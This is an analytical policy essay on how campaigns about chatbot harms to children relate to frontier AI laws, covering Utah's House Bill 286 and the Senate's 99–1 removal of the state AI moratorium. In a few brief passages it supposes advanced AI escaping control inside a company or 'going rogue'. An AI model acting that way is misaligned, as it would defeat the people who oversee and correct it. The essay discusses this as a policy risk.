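*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) combines the two agendas. It calls for testing chatbots "like drugs" for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and for banning the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. A single clause calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for either prohibited products aimed at children or systems that cause catastrophic harm. The signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

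Signing the principles is a small commitment, however. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, endorsed only their "spirit" and added eight demands about labor and related rights. For the coalition to help frontier oversight, child-safety groups would have to put their own time and influence into a bill that has no provisions for children. The evidence is better that frontier groups support child-safety legislation. Encode AI, which lobbies for frontier laws, backed Adam's Law, according to a California State Senate analysis, although that law deals only with children.

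Another benefit, Weiss told Transformer, is that concern for children has made safety part of the debate about AI, which had previously been about beating China. This could help frontier oversight if lawmakers who reject the China argument against child-safety rules become less willing to accept it against frontier rules. But they can easily treat the two kinds of rules differently, because age checks and parental controls do little to slow the training of a frontier model.

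The Trump administration has treated them differently. In its December 2025 executive order, it hinted that state child-safety laws would be exempt from federal preemption, as the law firm Mintz (2026) notes. Two months later, the White House called House Bill 286 "unfixable" in a letter obtained by Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he welcomes the attention to children but fears a patchwork of laws that each target a different risk. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and audits for frontier companies, with risks to children as one part. House Bill 286 had roughly this design at state level, and critics said children were only an excuse for it.

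### Is child safety a pretext?

*The AI Safety Racket*, an article in the conservative publication The Dossier, describes House Bill 286 as part of a covert campaign by effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors have funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. According to the article, the movement's allies find Republicans who distrust AI, present frontier regulation as child protection, commission favorable polls, hire well-connected local lobbyists, and then move quickly, before anyone asks who is paying. The article argues that the result benefits the movement and Anthropic, an AI company that supported SB 53, and calls the language about children "mere window dressing". A second Dossier article, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, claims that "safety" is a cover for censorship.

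Some of the Dossier's facts are accurate. It reports that Encode gave $10,000 to the bill's sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, on January 14, 2026, five days before he introduced it. The Utah Legislature's copy of the original bill is stamped January 19, and the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports the same donation. But the donation probably doesn't explain where the bill came from, because an analyst at the Secure AI Project, which lobbied alongside Encode, had already registered as a Utah lobbyist in October 2025.

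The Dossier is largely right that the bill copied SB 53. The half on catastrophic risk has the same thresholds for casualties and damage, the same definition of a frontier model and the same reporting deadlines. But Utah's bill added a substantive requirement for a child protection plan, which SB 53 lacks. Companies would have had to publish the plan, follow it and summarize their assessments of risks to children before putting a new model into a chatbot. The penalties were the same as for the catastrophic risk requirements.

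A better criticism is that the bill would have protected only some children, and a legislator who cared only about children would have written it differently. It covered only large frontier developers' chatbots with at least a million monthly users. That probably leaves out Character.AI, the app Sewell Setzer used, because its maker is far too small.

The money is harder to trace than The Dossier suggests. The Dossier links Encode, through the Future of Life Institute, to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major donor to effective altruist causes. But the 2024 tax records cited by the Washington Examiner list other donors, including $125,000 from part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's network and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. Both are progressive funders, which supports part of the criticism. The Secure AI Project has a clearer connection to Moskovitz, since its chief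 executive spent seven years at the organization through which Moskovitz does most of his giving.

The groups' names weren't secret either. On January 22, the Deseret News reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project had commissioned a poll in favor of the bill. Five days later, Fiefia presented the bill to a House committee with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt (Ginos, 2026, *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety*). Readers could see who had paid for the poll, but not who funded those groups. As for censorship, the bill didn't regulate political speech.

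The advocates reply that they want both. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the Washington Examiner that the group supports legislators of both parties in "protecting children and the public" from severe harm. Adam Billen of Encode said his group is nonpartisan, had worked with parents of victims, and had helped Ted Cruz and the Trump administration pass a law against sexual deepfakes. Encode's support for Adam's Law makes this reply more believable.

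The bill itself seems open about addressing catastrophic risks as well as child safety. Its opening lines describe protections for "frontier artificial intelligence models", and one section is headed "Public safety plan for catastrophic risks". The launch announcement in Utah Policy was titled *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. In a Deseret News opinion piece, a supporter argued for the bill on the grounds that bad actors could misuse AI on a large scale.

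Some of the bill's publicity was less balanced. A headline from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called it a "kids AI safety bill", although the statement itself also mentioned cybersecurity. The hint of an exemption from preemption gave supporters a motive to lead with child safety. Legislators had the text, but someone who saw only such headlines could have backed the bill without knowing what half of it did.

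A subtler problem with the Safe AI for Kids Act is that it would also affect adults. Some of its rules on data and liability protect users of any age. It also covers any chatbot available to the general public, so a state could keep a new version of ChatGPT from adults until an evaluator had certified it as safe for children. SB 53 gives California no comparable power over a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute doesn't hide this, since the requirement is in the text and Tegmark argues openly for approval before release. But legislators who vote for the bill to protect children would also be creating a licensing system for most public chatbots, and its supporters should tell them so.

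## The case that child safety diverts attention from catastrophic risk

Anton Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, expects that if legislatures respond to teenagers' suicides with age checks and parental controls, those laws will use up the political pressure that produced them. Miles Brundage worries that separate laws for separate risks will add up to a poor system. Some people mainly concerned about losing control of AI object that harm to children gives policymakers the wrong idea of what makes AI dangerous. These arguments don't depend on each other, so any of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

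### Narrow fixes and lost pressure

Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues that age limits "really work nowhere" because children lie about their age, talk their parents into giving them an adult account or move to sites with fewer safeguards. Once an age limit is law, a company can respond to any new tragedy by saying that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school got around it. The public then loses interest before legislators deal with the larger problem.

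Leicht thinks the larger problem is how increasingly persuasive AI systems influence people of any age. He thinks Congress will eventually have to pass laws on frontier AI, and he wants it to use concern for children to lay the foundations. He doesn't claim to know the best law, but he leans toward one that sets safety goals and lets licensed private organizations work out how companies should meet them. He recommends this approach more for near-term harms than for long-term risks, so even that law might leave weapons and loss of control for later.

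Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from having accounts on TikTok, Instagram and other major platforms. The Max Planck Society's *Social media* (2026) reports that surveys by the economist Christopher Roth and colleagues found 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds complying in March and April 2026, and only 6% in June. The country's online-safety regulator studied more than 4,000 families and found that the share of teens on social media had fallen from 86% to 81% after three months, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*.

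American age checks have had a small effect on how much time adults spend on pornography sites. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, studied laws in 25 states that require these sites to verify users' ages. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. Another 30 continued through VPNs, which hide a user's location, 10 moved to the sites that ignored the laws, and 10 stopped. The data cover only adults, and the indirect evidence about minors is inconclusive.

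Large chatbot companies couldn't ignore American law as easily as foreign pornography sites do, but teenagers could still go elsewhere. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, Dean Ball expects some to switch to websites hosted abroad that offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A child whose parent blocks ChatGPT from doing homework may turn to a service the parent can't see. Even so, Ball thinks the sensible law today is a narrow one that requires large AI companies to detect or verify age, limit content for minors and offer parental controls. He and Leicht agree that children will get around such rules but disagree about whether the rules are worth having anyway.

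These studies are also about keeping children out, so they have little bearing on laws that make companies change the product, such as Adam's Law, which requires companies to assess and reduce risks before release.

The evidence on blame is mixed. Of the Australian teenagers who kept using social media, 22% said parents, older siblings or other adults had helped them open a new account after a platform deactivated the old one. A company could use that as an excuse, as Leicht predicts. But the Australian law puts the duty on platforms, and The Next Web attributes the weak results to the platforms' failure to check ages. A legislature can limit the blame-shifting by making the company responsible for whether the check works.

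Leicht's political prediction, that efforts to pass wider laws will fade after a narrow law passes, is his most important one for frontier oversight. In Australia, those efforts didn't fade. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after another study had found that the ban had little effect, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to make it as strong as possible. His response fits Leicht's account because it kept attention on the narrow fix. But *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability* (McConvey, 2026) reports that by September the debate had moved on to the platforms' own responsibilities.

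In November, Parliament passed a "digital duty of care" (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026). As introduced, the bill set minimum safety standards for social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, with proposed penalties of up to A$109.2 million (Telecompaper, *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*, 2026). The ban's failure may not have caused this. *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, 2026) includes an independent review of the country's Online Safety Act in the bill's background, so a wider law may already have been on its way. But the ban didn't prevent it. The new law is broader than an age limit, though it regulates online services rather than frontier AI.

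*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, presents Britain as a second counterexample. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than such content, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. A petition to repeal the act gathered more than half a million signatures, but Parliament rejected repeal. But this history supports Leicht's advice, because campaigners used a child's death to get a broad law. It doesn't show what would have happened if Parliament had settled for a narrow one.

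### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers can show when a narrow law on chatbots and children would help or hurt the chances of a frontier AI law. Suppose that if legislators do nothing about chatbots and children, they have a 50% chance of taking up frontier AI and, once they have, a 40% chance of passing a law on it. The overall chance of a frontier law is then 20%.

| Child-safety law (illustrative) | Legislators take up frontier AI | They then pass a law | Overall chance |
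|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Parental controls only | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Audits and technical staff | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| An age limit that visibly fails | 60% | 40% | 24% |

In this example, parental controls have the effect Leicht fears. They halve the chance that legislators return to AI and don't make a frontier bill easier to pass. The audit law also makes legislators less likely to return to AI, but it leaves behind auditors and officials whom a frontier law could use. If the chance that legislators return falls from 50% to 40%, the audit law helps only if the chance that they then pass a bill rises above 50%. The last row is a simplified version of Australia's case, where people stayed dissatisfied.

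Preemption could outweigh all of this. If Congress passed child-safety rules and blocked state frontier laws in the same bill, states could have almost no chance of having an enforceable frontier law. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a June 2026 plan to trade children's safety rules for preemption, although Senator Marsha Blackburn's office promised that the deal would not preempt all state AI laws.

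The table's first row may not be a realistic option, because bills like the GUARD Act have so much support that advocates of frontier oversight probably couldn't stop them. These advocates have more influence over what such bills contain, so Leicht's argument is more useful as advice on drafting than as a reason to oppose child-safety laws.

### A patchwork of laws

Brundage's worry applies even if the public stays interested and legislators stay keen to regulate AI. Legislators may respond to each new harm with another law that has its own definitions, reporting requirements and enforcer. Companies would then have to satisfy conflicting rules, and some dangers would not be covered by any law. Transformer gives the example of a ban on offering children chatbots that are good at forming emotional attachments, which would do little to protect adults. Sonia Livingstone points out that adults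 are vulnerable to flattery and manipulation too.

If Brundage is right, we should expect some serious incidents that no law requires anyone to report, even in states with several AI laws. In California, for example, neither SB 243 nor SB 53 clearly requires OpenAI to report a teenager's death.

But frontier laws differ among themselves, and child-safety laws are not the main source of the inconsistency. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with the European Union's AI Act and other approaches. It finds that they broadly agree in outline but disagree over key definitions and scope, and such disagreement has often held up legislation.

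The best reply to Brundage is that separate laws are easier to pass and may converge later. About twenty states have copied California's privacy law, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. A combined bill gives opponents of either part a reason to block the whole bill. The White House opposed Utah's House Bill 286, which came close to Brundage's preferred design.

The federal rules that Brundage prefers could also be weak. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override stronger state AI laws and create no new AI regulator. The proposal had no policy on frontier risk, according to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*. Someone who cares about catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer a patchwork of state laws that includes SB 53 to uniform federal rules that omit it.

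### The wrong lesson about AI

The third argument is about what policymakers learn. Joseph Miller leads PauseAI UK, which campaigns to pause frontier AI development. He organized a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on AI's current harms. In his experience, most people in AI safety like the idea of such coalitions but have misgivings about actually working with groups that don't emphasize existential risk.

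A critic who replied to him online argued that policymakers need to understand that AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and that nobody has a reliable way to control such a system's goals, which is the core alignment problem. Listeners easily picture a better chatbot instead, so the critic considers talk about present harms mostly a distraction when it isn't connected to that problem. The critic also thinks the policies that would help are so drastic that leaders will adopt them only if they understand the danger fairly accurately.

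Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that passionate allies who understand the situation poorly would overwhelm a broad coalition (Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that the useful policies keep changing as the technology does, but a mass movement can't easily change its demands. Politicians could then satisfy a movement that wants "AI regulation" with rules that do little about the risks its founders had in mind. Leicht still favors groups with a narrow cause, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

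Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that cautious messages backfire. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that politicians took California's SB 1047 for an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors, reasoning that nobody who expected human extinction would ask for annual reports. Someone who helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both views. He also makes the bill sound weaker than it was, since it would have imposed a duty of care.

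Soares's better evidence is the response to his book on extinction risk, written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. But the sample is tiny, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. Soares's advice is also aimed at people who hide their real fears, so it doesn't apply to Megan Garcia or Matthew Raine, who talk about chatbots and children because that is what worries them.

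If the argument is right, people who come to AI policy through harm to children would misunderstand frontier risk and support the wrong laws. The New York parents' letter on the RAISE Act supports only the first part of this prediction. The parents probably misread what the act covers, but they still backed the kind of law that frontier advocates wanted.

Experiments have so far tested whether attention to catastrophic risk reduces concern about immediate harms, not the reverse. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites work by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. To test the critic's claim, researchers would have to show people a case of harm to a child and then measure how well they understand loss of control.

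Supporters of broad coalitions reply that an accurate message is useless if few people act on it. In a trial with 3,467 British adults, described in the same essay, extinction did less than any other AI harm to make people willing to act. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First adds that Congress will deal with AI in some way and that organized groups will shape the result.

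Allies can vote down a bad bill for different reasons, but to write a good one they have to agree on what it should do. One commentator who puts existential risk first thought Blackburn was concentrating on the wrong threats, including child safety, but agreed with her reasoning on the moratorium, that if Congress can't regulate AI, it shouldn't stop the states from trying. When allies are writing a bill, though, a senator who thinks only of chatbots may bargain away the part about weapons without realizing what it was for.

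### Do only radical policies help?

The critic conceded that a big coalition would make sense if there were effective policies that needed only more votes. But the critic's examples of helpful policies were barring private individuals from owning more than eight GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and negotiating an international pause with China. Both are far more drastic than audits and incident reports, and if nothing milder helps, a coalition that wins those has achieved little.

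The claim is plausible for loss of control. Publishing a risk assessment doesn't make a dangerous model safe, and a model could escape control inside the company before its release.

The claim is much less convincing for weapons. If a company tests a model before release, finds that it gives expert help with a pathogen and fixes the problem, fewer people can misuse it. Better security makes it harder for a government or criminal group to steal the weights and remove the safeguards. Open-weight models limit these benefits, as Ball argues, because no rule will reach every copy, but testing and security can still reduce the risk.

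Moderate measures may also be necessary for radical ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a deal with China that would limit how fast AI can improve itself and require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release (LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). Neither country could enforce such limits without people who know how to measure what a model can do. A domestic law requiring frontier testing would help train such people.

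Reporting rules have a similar use if they cover the right events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a recent incident involving OpenAI that European regulators learned about through a disclosure. It warns that similar incidents could go unreported because of limits in the EU's reporting duty, and notes doubts about whether American state laws are equipped to handle them.

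A coalition with child-safety groups could help pass rules on testing, security and whistleblowers even if many of its members never think about superintelligence. It is less likely to deliver an international pause, which would require large sacrifices from countries whose leaders would need to believe in the danger. PauseAI UK allowed for this difference at Miller's joint protest by marching with Pull the Plug while keeping its own sign-up page and its own demand, to slow down frontier development.

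## How far child safety explains the Senate's 99–1 vote

In June 2025, child-safety groups and groups worried about catastrophic risk both fought the moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would have covered state laws on frontier AI as well as those on chatbots, so if concern for children defeated it, child-safety campaigners greatly helped preserve states' ability to oversee frontier AI.

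### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House passed the ten-year moratorium on May 22 as part of President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, a package of tax cuts and spending that passed by one vote. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

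The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but its Byrd rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. States could share in a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they paused their AI laws for ten years.

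Tying the moratorium to a broadband fund got it past the Byrd rule but gave its opponents a new argument. The fund was part of a $42.5 billion program that pays for broadband in poorly served areas, and opponents warned that states could lose their share of the whole program. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what belongs in a budget bill, reviewed the measure again. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Cruz's revised text made clear that a state would risk its broadband grant only if it accepted some of the new money. But Axios (2025) concluded that the link to broadband had backfired on Cruz.

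By late June the vote looked close. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats seemed ready to strike the moratorium, and named four Republicans who strongly opposed it: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Marsha Blackburn. If every Democrat joined those four, they would have 51 votes, a bare majority.

### The Blackburn-Cruz deal

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to add a carve-out for state laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, unfair or deceptive practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn then dropped her plan to strike the moratorium. In a statement that Axios published, she said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". She said she also looked forward to working with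 him on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill she had long championed that his committee could advance or ignore.

However, the carve-out covered the listed subjects only as examples of "generally applicable" laws, and such laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems (Congressional Record, 2025). The amendment did not define either kind of burden.

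That same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the legal research institute LawAI, published an analysis of the clause, *The AI Moratorium*. They concluded that the burden test probably applied to every law on the list. One reason was that a comma separates the test from the list, which suggests that the test qualifies the whole list and not only the last item, common law (law that judges develop through their decisions). They also pointed out that common law is general and would rarely burden AI disproportionately, so a test that applied only to common law would have little effect.

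Suppose a state takes the federal money and tries to enforce a law for chatbots that talk to minors. The law requires a suicide protocol and a reminder every three hours that the child is talking to a machine. The attorney general argues that this is a child online safety law and therefore exempt. A chatbot company sues, arguing that the law isn't generally applicable because it covers only chatbots. The company adds that even if the words "child online safety" settle that point, the burden is disproportionate because AI companies bear all of it, while a forum where adults talk to teenagers has no such duties.

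If the court accepts either argument, the state can't enforce its law until the five years are over. The attorney general might drop the case before the court rules, because a state that took the new money and broke the terms could lose broadband grants.

The state would have a better chance with a law that didn't mention AI, such as a ban on any online service encouraging a child to self-harm. But the moratorium already exempted generally applicable laws before Blackburn negotiated the new carve-out, so the carve-out most reliably protected laws that were already exempt. It was weakest for the chatbot laws that child-safety campaigners wanted states to pass.

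Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagreed. He had first proposed the moratorium. In the institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, he dismissed the idea that the clause contained big loopholes. He expected states to abuse the exception by regulating AI through laws not labeled as AI regulation.

Arnold and Bullock accepted that the clause could be read in other ways, but they expected companies to go to court over it anyway, and years of litigation would have hurt a state almost as much as losing. Thierer's worry also shows why a clear exemption was hard to write. Without some test, a legislature could have called almost any AI law a child-safety law, but a law written specifically for chatbots would probably have failed this test.

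### Monday's objections

By Monday, more than 130 organizations had signed a letter against the deal. Common Sense Media and Encode led the list, which also included the Future of Life Institute, the Music Artists Coalition and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Doug Fiefia, the Utah representative who introduced House Bill 286 the following January, also signed. The letter's main argument was that recent AI laws burden AI systems by design, because legislators wrote them to address problems that AI had created.

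Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she listed chatbot bills that states could not put into effect under the deal. A New York proposal would have required chatbots to offer suicide hotline information, and one in Minnesota would have barred minors from using companion chatbots for recreation.

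Cantwell also warned that parents and states suing social media companies would have to prove that the laws they relied on put no undue burden on the companies. The amendment didn't assign the burden of proof. But her broader concern about these lawsuits was reasonable, because the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, which could plausibly include the algorithms that recommend videos to teenagers.

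The populist right also attacked the deal. Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis said on Bannon's show that tech lobbyists had left a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end legal protections for children and content creators, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Both reportedly called Blackburn's office.

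Late that night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. She warned that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed KOSA and a law on online privacy (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

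### Other explanations

Blackburn put children first when she explained her position, but musicians may have mattered to her just as much. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which Nashville's music industry had championed, makes people liable for using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission. According to Townhall, Punchbowl News reported in the week before the deal that Blackburn feared the moratorium would override her state's approach to likeness rights. Senator Lindsey Graham, who was trying to bring her and Cruz together, told Privacy Daily (2025) that her concern was copyright. Cruz insisted that the ELVIS Act was safe from the moratorium.

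Axios (2025) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn had two main motives, protecting Tennessee's AI laws and continuing her long fight for children's online safety. Her behavior can't show which was stronger, because she accepted the deal on the moratorium on state AI laws when she thought it served both and left it when she learned that it might serve neither.

States' rights explain more of the opposition outside Blackburn's office than child safety does. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. The governors, including Tennessee's Bill Lee, wrote to congressional leaders on June 27. They said they supported Trump's bill and his goal of American dominance in AI but could not accept a provision that took away their states' power to protect people.

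This opposition helps explain why the moratorium was in trouble before the weekend, but it explains less of what happened on Monday, since Blackburn made her deal two days after the governors' letter.

The defense of state authority isn't really separate from child safety. The governors' examples of good state laws included Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, especially children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her first reaction to the moratorium was that Texas had just passed a law to protect children. She was defending her state's authority partly because Texas had used it that way.

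Thierer blamed populism, telling the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans had made the difference. Davis called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for monopolists and said he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral. Trump never endorsed the moratorium in public, although Cruz told the Senate that the president had privately called the compromise "terrific". A public endorsement might have kept some Republicans from opposing it. The populists also called Blackburn during the hours in which she changed her mind. But they too used children to make their case against the deal.

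Fear of catastrophe played a smaller part, though some opponents expressed it. Greene wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. In mid-June, Salon (2025) described Bannon's warnings about AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, planned advertisements reminding conservatives that Cruz and others had once worried about superhuman AI "going rogue".

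None of Blackburn's public reasons concerned catastrophic AI risk. The populists may be the better allies for frontier oversight. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, Axios reported.

Groups that worry about catastrophic risk also did much of the work of defeating the moratorium. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI a lot of the credit. LawAI found the flaw in the carve-out, and on Monday advocacy groups brought its analysis to the Senate's leaders. But the flaw mattered to Blackburn because she wanted to protect children and artists. A similar analysis showing that the deal would block frontier AI laws would probably not have moved her, because she had already signed on to a deal that plainly blocked them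 in states that took the money.

### What 99–1 does and doesn't show

The margin is poor evidence of how many senators cared about child safety, or even of how many opposed the moratorium. Cruz had given up before the vote early on Tuesday. He told the Senate that the compromise would have "passed easily" if the other side hadn't backed out. He then withdrew it, said that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead.

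Cruz himself voted to remove the provision he had spent weeks defending. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed Trump's whole bill, cast the only vote against removal, according to Brown and O'Brien (2025) in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. So the vote shows that no other senator wanted to go on record for an unpopular provision that was bound to fail, not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Some of them still hoped to override state laws in another way.

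The positions senators took before the deal collapsed are more informative. Without Blackburn, the 47 Democrats and the other three Republicans on the Tribune's list had 50 votes, one short of a majority. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota had also said he opposed the moratorium, and Susan Collins of Maine later helped offer the amendment to remove it. If these senators had voted in line with those positions, opponents could have won without Blackburn.

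But Cramer had been talking about the ten-year version, and either he or Johnson might have accepted five years with exemptions. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the moratorium looked like it might survive only hours before the vote. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for the AI Policy Network, recalled that around one in the morning everyone realized the votes "weren't there". Both accounts fit a close contest that Blackburn's reversal decided. Her own vote may have mattered less than the effect of her reversal on other Republicans, who could no longer say the deal protected children.

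Child safety was therefore probably necessary for the moratorium to fall the way it did, but it was not sufficient. It was one of the two main things Cruz had to offer Blackburn, and doubts about whether he had delivered it helped to break the deal. But Cruz needed Blackburn, and so had a reason to bargain over child safety, only because the governors, the Democrats and the populists had already brought the Senate close to an even split.

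The lopsided vote did make it awkward to restore the moratorium. Opponents had told Obsolete they feared that the majority leader, John Thune, would put it back in a final amendment full of Republican priorities, the kind that usually passes on party lines. Restoring it could also have endangered the bill in the House, where Greene had said she would vote against the bill if it came back with the moratorium. The House passed the final version by only 218 to 214, so two changed votes would have defeated it.

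### A narrower moratorium might have passed

Transformer's editor bets that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws on extreme risks, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. This is speculation, but Blackburn's conduct supports it. She had been willing to leave frontier laws unprotected from the moratorium for five years in return for safeguards for children and artists, and she withdrew from the deal because the safeguards looked defective.

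TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, had already suggested a moratorium limited to state laws "related specifically to the development of frontier AI models" until there were national standards. Such a bill would have given child-safety groups and songwriters much less reason to oppose it. The governors might still have objected on principle, but none of the laws they mentioned in their letter was specifically about frontier models.

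But many of the child-safety groups had asked the Senate to strike the whole moratorium, both before and after the deal. Some might have kept opposing it even with a sound carve-out. Blackburn seems less likely to have joined them.

### What survived

The vote left states free to pass and enforce frontier AI laws. New York's legislature had approved the RAISE Act earlier in June, and California's was still considering SB 53. Both bills have since become law, and the House's moratorium would have made them unenforceable for ten years.

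The Senate's version threatened those two laws less, because it bound only states that took the money, and both states could probably have afforded to refuse it. According to Obsolete, New York's expected share of the existing broadband program was 0.3% of its state budget, compared with 22% for Montana. Cantwell thought the Commerce Secretary could force states to accept the new money by withholding approval of their broadband plans. If she was wrong, the Senate's version would have done the most damage in poorer, rural states that might later have wanted to copy California or New York.

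Even a moratorium that a state could refuse might have made that state's legislators hesitate. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that companies had originally wanted to make state lawmakers doubt whether their bills would hold up. The consultant also thought the proposal had made it harder for national Democrats to oppose state AI laws, because doing so now meant siding with Cruz and Trump. In 2024, prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had helped stop SB 1047. Supporters of the RAISE Act had feared that New York's senators, Chuck Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, would similarly press Governor Hochul for a veto, but neither had taken a position by late June.

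The victory may have hurt the chances of Blackburn's own child-safety bill, KOSA. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that by walking away from Cruz she had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the bill. But a senior Democratic aide thought the defeat had exposed Cruz's weakness as chairman and that Congress now had to act. Cruz still decided which technology bills his committee would take up, and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that handles both KOSA and AI, had already promised to keep working on preemption.

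## Congress since the vote: child safety as a bargaining chip

The White House took up preemption again in December 2025, this time promising from the start to leave child-safety laws alone. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered excessive.

The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) tells federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a bill for Congress that would override them, since an executive order can't do so itself. The proposed bill must leave in place "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, along with most state rules on data centers and on how state governments buy and use AI.

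Frontier laws have no such protection. The 2025 moratorium threatened both kinds of law, so child-safety groups and frontier advocates both had reason to fight it. Under the order's plan, a group that cared only about children could accept the override and lose little.

The order doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and it singles out only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. But parts of it could easily apply to frontier AI laws such as California's SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure and reporting requirements. The Commerce Department must look for state laws that may force AI developers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

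The exception protects child-safety laws less than it appears to, because it binds only the officials who draft the bill. The order also creates a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directs the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Neither provision exempts child safety, so even California's SB 243 could in principle be a target.

The order is also unclear about laws that cover both child safety and frontier AI, as Utah's House Bill 286 would have done. The White House opposed that whole bill, so including child-safety provisions did not win it an exemption.

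### The offer of June 2026

By June 2026 the White House was offering to help pass federal child-safety laws in return for preemption. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the administration was negotiating with key senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), age-verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their own voice and likeness.

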